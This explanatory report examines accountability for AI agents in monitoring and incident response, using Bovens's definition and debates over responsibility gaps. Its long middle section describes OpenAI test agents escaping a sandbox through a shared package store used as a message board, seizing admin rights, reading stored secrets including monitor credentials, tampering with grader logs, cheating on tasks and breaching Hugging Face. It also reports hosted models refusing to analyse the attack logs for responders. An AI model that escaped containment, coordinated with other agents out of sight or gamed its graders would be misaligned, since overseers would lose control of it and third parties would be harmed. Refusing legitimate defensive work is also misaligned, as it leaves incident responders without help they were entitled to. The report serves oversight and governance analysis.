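# Accountability when AI agents do monitoring and incident response

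## What accountability requires, and which jobs AI agents now hold

Someone is accountable when they have to explain their conduct to a person or body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. Companies now use agents to monitor other systems (including other AI systems), sort alerts, investigate incidents, repair outages and review code, work that used to belong to security analysts and on-call engineers. When an agent misses a warning or does damage, who must answer for it depends a good deal on how the work was divided between people and agents.

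In an invented case, a payroll company buys an AI agent for triage, the sorting of alerts by whether they are real and how urgent they are. At 2:14 one night, a detection rule raises an alert because an account belonging to the backup system has logged in to a database server from an unfamiliar address. The agent finds a server migration in the change calendar for that night, treats the login as part of it and closes the alert. At 2:40 a second agent, which investigates suspicious data transfers, detects a large one from the same server. It finds the closed alert and relies on it to close its own case. The login was an intruder's, and by breakfast the intruder has copied the bank details of 40,000 people. Nobody was called overnight because the head of security had switched on automatic closing for low-severity alerts in the spring, and an analyst was not due to review the night's 400 closed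 alerts until nine.

### The jobs and the phases of a response

People did both agents' jobs long before AI models could. Monitoring means inspecting another system's activity and raising alerts. At the payroll company a simple rule did this, but the monitor may also be an AI model. Triage comes next, then investigation, which establishes what happened and why, and containment, which stops the incident from spreading, for instance by isolating a server. Code review happens outside incidents. A reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and approves or rejects it before it goes live.

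In the United States, a usual reference for how monitoring and incident response fit together is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 version drew incident response as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. This suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could deal with one in a day or two. The third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the circle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and are continuous. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response, and lessons feed back into all six functions as soon as anyone learns them.

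Monitoring falls under Detect and containment under Respond. Code review has no category of its own, and the closest match is secure software development, under Protect. Triage spans Detect and Respond. Someone analyses the alert, declares an incident if it meets set criteria, and then estimates its severity and urgency. Nelson and colleagues call the weighing of risk and priority "perhaps the most critical decision points" in the process. The payroll company's agent worked just before that point, where wrongly marking an alert benign means that nobody declares an incident and none of the later phases happen.

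Automation at this stage is old. The volume of events is so high that Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to rely on technical filters that cut it down to something people can read. A filter of that kind leaves the verdict to an analyst. The agent in the payroll company gave the verdict and shut the case, and it was also the agent's business to decide whether to escalate, that is, to pass the case to someone with more authority or expertise. (NIST's own usage is narrower: there "escalation" means adding resources or time, and bringing in higher management is "elevation".)

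### Decision rights and delegation

A decision right is the recognised authority to take a given decision, such as stopping or restarting a system. Nelson and colleagues expect a response policy to state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that leadership may reserve drastic steps for itself, such as rebuilding a critical service. Their examples of roles are all people or organisations: leaders, incident handlers, lawyers, press officers, the owners of affected systems and outside contractors. They treat software as a tool, and suggest that companies consider letting security tools quarantine malware or disconnect an infected machine automatically. They recommend, which is stronger in their grading, that human handlers still be able to choose containment measures by hand. If an outside provider does the work, they want the contract to define the provider's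 authority to act, including whether it may switch off a service immediately.

An agent gets its decision rights by delegation. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and the delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which a task and its authority pass. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegation from merely dividing up a task, because delegating also assigns authority and responsibility, and so brings in accountability for the outcome. The paper warns about what organisation theorists call the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. A small misunderstanding can then spread through a long chain of agents, with each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". The second agent in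 the payroll company treated a verdict this way. The paper recommends that an agent stop and challenge a request, or ask a person, when the request breaks no rule but is ambiguous in context.

Tomašev and colleagues also want tighter limits on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as flagging a database entry. Closing an alert can do irreversible harm. An analyst can reopen the alert with a click but can't recover the nearly seven hours lost between 2:14 and nine o'clock, and in security work a delay can account for all of the harm.

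Separation of duties is an older safeguard, which requires that whoever makes a change is not the only one who approves it. Nelson and colleagues list it among the principles for granting access. It works only if the second check is independent of the first. The payroll company used two agents, but the second did not, in effect, provide an independent check.

### Bovens's definition, and whether an agent fits it

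The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens developed his definition of accountability for the institutions of the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that in ordinary political talk the word "resembles a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to check whether a given official was accountable. Under his definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

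In Bovens's definition of accountability, the actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum must be somebody in particular, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens therefore denies that transparency amounts to accountability, since a body can publish everything without any specific forum examining it. The actor must be under a formal or informal obligation to give the account, and must justify its conduct as well as report it, so propaganda does not count. The forum must be able to question the actor and to approve or condemn what it did. Consequences range from fines and dismissal to bad publicity or a veto on the actor's decisions. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament acts on it. Scholars disagree about whether consequences are a necessary part of accountability. Bovens holds that they must be possible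 but need not be imposed, because without that possibility the actor is only supplying information.

An AI agent can meet some of the requirements on this list. It can supply a record of what it did and a reason for it, and the triage agent's reason (a migration in the calendar) was sensible. It will answer questions for as long as anyone asks, but a language model questioned the next day composes its answers from whatever records it has, and these answers may not match what produced the verdict at 2:14. A forum can judge the verdict wrong. The obligation to report seems to belong to someone else, because the agent reports only if someone has set it up to do so.

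It is unclear whether an AI agent can face consequences in the sense that accountability requires. The company can withdraw the agent's right to close alerts, have the vendor retrain it, or replace it. Bovens counts a forum's power to block decisions among the consequences, so some of these measures qualify on a generous reading. But a company would do the same to a faulty detection rule, and nobody thinks that this holds the rule accountable. In Bovens's account, consequences also work in advance, because actors foresee the judgement and adjust their conduct. For this to apply to an agent, the prospect of withdrawal or retraining would have to affect what it does during the night shift. Whether it does is an open empirical question. Such an effect might also be unwelcome, since an agent with something to lose has a reason to hide its mistakes. For now, it seems safer to treat the agent as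 a source of evidence and to look for the accountable actor among the people and organisations around it.

### Four things that are not accountability

Discussions of AI failures often run accountability together with its neighbours. The payroll breach gives a different answer for each.

| Term | Question | Answer in the payroll breach |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose act or omission led to the harm? | The intruder, both agents, whoever wrote a calendar entry too vague to rule the login out, the head of security |
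| Moral responsibility | Whom can others justly blame? | Besides the intruder, perhaps the head of security, if nobody had measured how often the agent missed real attacks |
| Liability | Who has a legal duty to pay or to bear punishment? | Possibly the company, possibly the vendor; it depends on the law and the contract |
| Auditability | Can an outsider reconstruct what happened? | Yes, if the logs hold both verdicts and the calendar entry as it stood that night |
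| Accountability | Who must explain, to whom, and at what risk? | The head of security to the board; the company to regulators and customers |

Any of these can be present without the others. The triage agent is a cause of the breach, but it would be odd to blame it. The company might have to pay even if everyone in it took reasonable care. With perfect logs, the breach could be auditable but no one accountable for it, because nobody with power over the company had any right to demand an explanation.

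### Many hands

Some cells in the table contain several names. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, a term from a 1980 article by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. People follow rules they did not make, add some of their own, and leave before the results are known. Bovens says the organisation's conduct then comes from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The setting that closed low-severity alerts automatically could easily remain in use after the manager who chose it has left.

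Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to cope. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, without having to identify individuals. It can start at the top and let each layer of management question the layer below. It can pick any member and hold that person answerable for everything, which is quick but usually unfair, except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed, which is the fairest way but demands the most evidence. In the payroll company's case, the forum would need to know who had read the vendor's test results, who wrote the calendar entry, and what the head of security knew about missed attacks when switching on automatic closing.

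Software adds its own barriers to accountability. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts four that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed in 1996: many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership of software without liability for it. Her example of many hands was the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that many programmers and executives had a part in and that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. All four barriers have a counterpart in the payroll company. The
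statement "The agent misread the calendar" is true, but it blames the computer. People accept an occasional wrong verdict as the kind of bug all software has, and the vendor's licence may well disclaim responsibility for it.

### The responsibility gap and its critics

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people took part. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias makes the more radical claim that with some machines, there may be nobody who is responsible.

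1. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator. An operator who uses the machine as described answers for the results, and the maker answers if the machine departs from the description. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is to blame for it; if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
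3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs. Nobody can open up a neural network and read off what it has learned, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.
4. Neither maker nor operator can therefore predict or control what such a machine does in a given case, and it would be unjust to blame either of them for it.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

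So there will be harms for which no one is responsible, and more of them as the machines spread. Matthias also considers the obvious remedy, which is to have a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. He points out that if an expert were available to check every machine, nobody would need the machine. Likewise, a team with enough people to check how an agent handles hundreds of alerts in the middle of the night would not need the agent.

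Two of these steps look weaker for today's agents than for Matthias's examples, which include lifts that adapt to the traffic in a building. A language model does most of its learning before release, and its weights usually stay fixed while it works, so the vendor can at least test what it sells. The model is still opaque and fairly unpredictable. Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. He says in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help assign responsibility. But a head of security who deploys an agent knowing from testing that it dismisses one real attack in fifty has chosen to take that risk, and a board can ask them to justify the choice.

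Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), rejects the idea of a responsibility gap outright, opposing both the pessimists who want to scale back or halt AI systems because of the gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), is more guarded. He takes a gap to exist when a system's autonomy leaves no one responsible for what it did. He does not deny that this can happen, but asks when it would. Suppose an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, having made no effort to foresee the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is to blame even though the vehicle is autonomous. In his view, carelessness and malice never create a gap, so a gap can arise only among people who took due care, and those who warn of gaps have yet to describe such a situation properly.

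From this Königs concludes that gaps are not much to worry about. Careless developers and operators would still be responsible, so gaps would not reward carelessness, as is commonly feared. He adds that people can be made to pay for damage even when they are not blameworthy. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. Kiener (2025) holds that AI harms have too many responsible parties, where others see too few.

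The disagreement is largely about whether a person must control the particular output or only the decision to deploy the agent, including its settings, tests and limits. Nobody at the payroll company controlled the verdict at 2:14, so the first view leaves the gap Matthias describes. On the second view, several people had enough control. This view fits better with how we treat employers and the owners of dangerous dogs, and it gives a forum something to ask about. But it leaves a problem when many people contribute to the outcome, which Königs expressly avoids by stipulating that his engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone. At the payroll company, the vendor, the head of security and the migration team might each have been a little careless, or each careful enough on its own, and the combination could still have caused the breach.

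### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that when an automated system fails, someone tends to be blamed, often the wrong person, whereas philosophers worry that no one will be. Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

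At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the pumps that were keeping the core cool. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the automation handed control to the pilots, who stalled the plane. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that plane, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to certification, which counts an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilot is the only component that can officially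 fail.

Elish's most recent case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the safety features Volvo built into the car, which would probably have stopped it in time. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who could still be prosecuted when Elish wrote.

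She allows that the operators may have made mistakes. The pilots did pull the nose up, and the safety driver may have been watching a video. She also notes that operators are not always blamed. With the Therac-25, the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and the press blamed the computer. She expects crumple zones mostly right after a heavily publicised accident, and where the operators could see at least partly that something was wrong but lacked the information, authority or practical means to fix it. Her evidence is a handful of cases, mainly about American press coverage and perceptions of blame, and she leaves legal liability aside.

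The analyst at the payroll company could end up with the blame. The analyst came in at nine with 400 closed alerts to review, which would take until 3:40 p.m. at a minute each. People who check automated decisions also tend to accept them (automation bias). But if the procedure names the analyst as the reviewer of closed alerts, on paper a human was in charge the whole time.

### Four questions for real cases

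The same four questions apply to any incident of this kind.

Accountability requires establishing who could have stopped the system, reopened the alert or changed the setting. Being named in a procedure is not enough if the person lacked the time or information to act.

A company that voluntarily publishes a frank account is being open, but it is accountable in Bovens's sense only if some forum could press it to explain further.

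Accountability requires evidence that survives the incident. Nelson and colleagues call for recording the actions taken during an investigation and preserving the record's integrity and origin. When agents investigate, the record has to cover what each agent read, whose verdict it relied on, and what it concluded.

Those who bore the consequences include the people harmed, as well as anyone who lost a job, a contract or a lawsuit. If someone who could not have decided otherwise took the blame, there is reason to suspect that they served as a crumple zone.

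## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. In the seven weeks before, OpenAI staff had come across the agents' unusual behaviour three times, and each time the work either continued or stopped only briefly. Most of the evidence about those decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Its timeline records the agents' actions to the minute but gives much less detail about what staff did.

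The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off the safeguards in its public products and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents. They had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, played a smaller part.

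### Late May: the first sighting

The behaviour began in training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but it had given them all the same Artifactory login, which let them use Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way through Artifactory to the internet, partly through tips from the board.

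Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's narrative mentions this in a single sentence and does not identify the team or specify whether it told anyone or had the authority to halt a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May, has sections on detecting and triaging safety incidents and on who is responsible for managing risk, but it deals mainly with models that outsiders can use.

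The harm from carrying on was hard to see at the time. OpenAI trained the research model behind the breach while the board and the route to the internet were open. When staff later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model, they found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during the run, and that training had rewarded some agents for going out of bounds. One agent was supposed to recreate a program. Instead, it broke into the place where OpenAI kept the program, copied it and got credit for a correct answer.

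### 27 June: an alert, and advice to continue

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

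OpenAI gives no reasons for the advice. The word "advised" suggests that someone else had the final say, perhaps the researchers who owned the run, but the report doesn't identify anyone. A charitable guess is that an on-call engineer could have mistaken the scanning for part of the test, since a hacking test naturally sets off hacking alarms. The responders also seem to have missed the administrator access, which staff found only on 5 July. Even so, they knew that agents supposed to work alone were exchanging messages and reaching beyond their own sandboxes, and ExploitGym required neither. A pause would probably have done little more than delay some test results.

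### 4 to 7 July: an outage, a repair and a restart

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, incident responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised add-ons and other signs that someone had taken over the service with administrator rights. This time OpenAI acted quickly. It took the service offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. It also removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

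The leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. As far as they knew, they had a compromised service and had closed the known hole, so the restart looks reasonable. The rebuild had also wiped the board, but only as a side effect, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post OpenAI published with the report. If the leaders had known about the board, they would have had to consider whether agents that had learned to find one another would do so again another way. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new board by that afternoon. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart.

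### 8 to 20 July: the breach and the last alert

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers to look for answers to the test, using publicly exposed login credentials and flaws in the company's systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of the servers and took four private code repositories and some internal data.

OpenAI did not notice the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's monitoring tool did not raise an alert until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when it flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, triggered the alert.

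Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In its narrative, OpenAI describes this as "shortly after investigating the initial alert", and the interval can be found only in the timeline at the back of the report. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert, and took control of the machine their sandbox ran on. Some of the responders evidently had the means to stop the runs, but OpenAI does not say in the report who decided to stop them or what delayed the decision. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and it became clear that the two companies were investigating the same event.

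### What each team thought it was looking at

Ranjit Singh, who studies the oversight of AI agents, argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) that people at the two companies saw the same activity as different kinds of problem. In Singh's account, a researcher who reads an agent's transcript sees odd model behaviour and may note it for later study. A security system registers suspicious logins or traffic, and an analyst checks whether an attack is under way. Whoever runs a shared service sees a fault and gets the service running again.

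The dates support him fairly well. By 5 July, OpenAI's employees collectively knew that agents were communicating, that some had reached the internet, that they were moving through the internal network and that they had seized a service with administrator rights. Anyone who knew all four facts would have had strong grounds to stop the evaluations. As far as the report shows, the May team knew about the communication and the internet access, the June responders knew about the communication and the movement through the network, and the July leaders knew only about the seized service.

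Different specialisms explain only part of the failure. The June responders were handling a security alert and correctly identified the message board, but eight days later the leaders of another security response had not heard of it. A finding got lost between two rounds of incident response, which is a more ordinary failure than a clash of professional viewpoints and should be easier to fix. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also emphasizes incident response and points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

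### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described its reforms in the technical report and the blog post. The report lists most of them under "Changes made", although it describes many as still in development or planned ("is developing", "will").

| Measure | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Required for all training and evaluation runs with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
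| Notifying security and research staff | In place, with a goal of 30 minutes from when concerning activity surfaces |
| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | In place; the people paged may end the experiment |
| Pausing work after a severe alert | Expected of staff who cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that it is a false positive |
| Stopping a run automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
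| A company-wide tool for halting runs by type of job, agent or test | In development |
| Severity levels that trigger escalation | In development |
| Decision rights for pausing work, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart | Promised as part of a new protocol, with no holders named |

Under the new pause rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Notification and decision together may take up to an hour, so on 19 July the rule would have halted the runs by about 13:03, well before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

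It is harder to say how the rule would have worked on 27 June. The responders had found real activity, so the alert was not literally false, and the rule would probably have required them to pause the run. But if staff count real activity that they think is harmless as a false positive, the same people could reach the same verdict within thirty minutes. Much therefore depends on the severity levels, which OpenAI had not finished in August.

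Within a month, a real incident tested these safeguards. On 20 September, an agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. It is unclear when the two and a half hours began, but on any reading more than two hours passed between the start of the human check and the stop. OpenAI's example of a most severe alert is the violation of a critical security boundary, and an agent that was supposed to be isolated reaching the internet seems to qualify. Detection therefore comfortably beat its target, but OpenAI apparently missed its half-hour target for pausing the work, unless staff had rated the alert as less severe. OpenAI then suspended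 training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, a much stronger reaction than any of its responses before the breach.

By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, some of the planned tools existed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitors now track all activity by OpenAI's most advanced research models, and if a model reaches the internet, the system automatically pages security staff and pauses the work. Another system, Control Room, can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to 日本時事新聞, it acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if researchers didn't build a stop function into the program. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too.

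When an agent reaches the internet, the on-call engineer therefore no longer has to make the first decision. If agents leave notes for one another, someone would still need to judge how serious that is. The barriers are also imperfect. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new defences. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the new monitoring at "about 20% of compute overhead".

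### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI already used such monitors on its coding agents and on many training runs, but had not switched them on for these evaluations.

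The claim rests on a test in which staff ran the monitors over old records, already knowing what had happened. OpenAI adds that it had improved the monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation", so their success on this incident is to be expected. Neither publication gives a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many other alerts would have competed for the same engineers' attention. Still, the claim about detection is plausible. The agents were remarkably open in their reasoning (one called its own plan "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead), and on 20 September the monitors caught a new case in live use within minutes.

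The agents took secrets from the first Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July. By then they had been back on the internet for three days, and some 44 hours earlier they had broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. A page a little over a day ahead could have spared Hugging Face but not that customer. OpenAI had also received an actual alert two weeks ahead, and a person had noticed a warning sign more than six weeks ahead. An extra page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the work. OpenAI partly concedes this. In the technical report it says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post it says that they "should have".

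### Who OpenAI had to answer to

Responders reported to OpenAI executives, and OpenAI says that the investigation and repairs went through its usual safety governance, which involves the Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The research organisation METR ran an outside inquiry, but its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies. State governments have more power to demand answers. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that others had asked it to preserve documents. California sued the company in November.

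Those documents may matter because the public record contains more of the models' reasoning than the employees'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. The blog post does quote the models, but it too contains no verbatim reasoning from employees. Some agents had tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool automated graders, but OpenAI found no case in which this altered the logs its monitors read. The public can therefore read what an agent wrote to itself while it was breaking into Hugging Face, but not why the on-call staff thought on 27 June that the run could continue.

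In September OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex ones take longer. Employees overruled by their managers can appeal to senior leadership, and by November the Safety Advisory Group was settling disputes. The procedure would have given the team in May an obvious place to report what it saw. One of the first six cases was another instance of agents in separate training samples using Artifactory as a message board. But the procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI sets the deadlines and decides the appeals. In Bovens's terms, the procedure makes the company more open but leaves it accountable mainly to itself.

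Hugging Face suffered the intrusion, while OpenAI lost time by stopping one kind of training on its next models for two weeks and putting its largest planned run on hold. Neither publication mentions consequences for any individual. The on-call staff of 27 June would be natural candidates for Elish's moral crumple zone, since they had looked at the evidence and let the run continue, possibly without knowing what colleagues had seen in May. So far OpenAI has not named them and has called it a process failure.

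### "Rogue" agents and delegated discretion

Much of the discussion of the breach has been about agents "going rogue". Singh objects that this makes the agents' autonomy the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions they ran in. Much in the record supports him. OpenAI gave the agents a shared login and very large reasoning budgets. It also set them 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT.

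The missed warnings do not fully settle who was responsible. Some agents read the board, recognised what was going on and refused to join in, while others noticed that they were probably out of bounds and carried on without any person telling them to. The word "rogue" therefore partly fits the individual agents. But OpenAI trained the models as well as running the test, so it also has to explain any defect in their character. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the causes were a combination of models improving faster than expected and things the company could change internally. Responsibility would be harder to divide at a business like the payroll company, which buys its agents from a vendor.

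Singh suggests asking instead what OpenAI had handed over. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion, which is the judgement about how to carry out a task. In their main example, an agent in a biology laboratory had to average the movements of a group of flies. It used the movements of a single fly instead, and by luck the result fell within the accepted range. Only a review of the agent's steps exposed the shortcut.

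In ExploitGym, OpenAI wanted the agents to get an answer by exploiting a particular flaw, and let them decide how. Most of the agents involved found the answer by cheating, then kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check their method. The grader didn't check it, so the attack gained them nothing.

The idea fits less well in two places. OpenAI had delegated the choice of method, but it had tried to prevent agents from breaking out of the sandbox. Also, discretion in this sense passes from a person to an agent, whereas on the message board agents took direction from one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although nobody with authority had given it.

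Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene in time only if they know enough about the system, can observe what it does and can control it. A pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it. On 27 June the responders could observe the agents' activity and could probably have had the run stopped. But they may well not have known enough about the system, including that other agents had already used the board on their way to the internet.

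### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined this term in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. In Singh's summary of her account, people repeatedly judged the risks manageable until technical problems became acceptable, and earlier decisions to go ahead became grounds for accepting further problems. He sees the same danger in the restart of 7 July, when the repair of a service seemed reason enough to continue.

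OpenAI's repeated decisions to carry on superficially resemble the pattern Vaughan described, but ignorance better explains the July restart. People have to know about a problem before they can get used to it, and the leaders in July had not heard of the message board. Vaughan's idea may fit 27 June. Models often cheat on tests, usually by finding answers on public websites or in old versions of a program, and OpenAI says it constantly works to patch such tricks. Staff who dealt with cheating all the time could have taken the message board for one more instance. This is a conjecture, and checking it would require knowing the employees' own reasoning from June.

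OpenAI needs someone outside the team who can refuse a restart if staff had grown used to the behaviour, or a reliable way to pass findings from one incident response to the next if they did not know about it. Singh's proposal would cover both cases. Before work resumed, a safety team would assess what research and security staff had found. It could demand changes beyond the repaired service and withhold approval, and the company would record its reasons.

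OpenAI has partly addressed this problem. Its August list of decision rights includes approving a restart. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Someone writing such a document on 6 July would have had to ask what the agents had been doing in Artifactory, and might have found the responders who had worked it out nine days earlier. But the proposal as worded would not have applied to the 7 July restart, because it covers training and OpenAI was restarting a set of evaluations.

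## AI agents as investigators after the breach

Two groups outside OpenAI reconstructed the July attack, and both used AI models to read most of the records. Hugging Face had to find out quickly what the intruder had touched. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had been doing and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both non-profits that study risks from AI. No board or court could read the records itself, so anyone judging the incident would have to rely on reconstructions like these.

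### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, this triage flagged the attack by correlating several signals. The company's longer report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is less flattering. According to a summary of it by the IT firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had produced signals, but nothing raised the severity of the alerts as it should have, so nobody connected the signals during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the triage correlated the signals late.

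The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, nearly 58 hours after they first took secrets early on Saturday. The security team had already cut off network access by then. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face does not give the hour of the first signal or say when the system first paged a person. It says it has since fixed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone "in minutes, any day of the week", which presumably did not happen that weekend.

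Faster paging solves only part of the problem, because the page depends on the severity that triage assigns, and that severity was wrong. Faster paging would not have helped the payroll company, where the agent had closed the alert as benign. Hugging Face was also somewhat lucky, because the attack was already fading by the time it shut the agents out. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on the Sunday. They suspect that some outside process killed the runs but do not know which.

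### Why the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first gave the attack logs to leading models hosted by their suppliers. Analysing an attack requires a model to read many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the suppliers' safety filters blocked these requests. Hugging Face complained that the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

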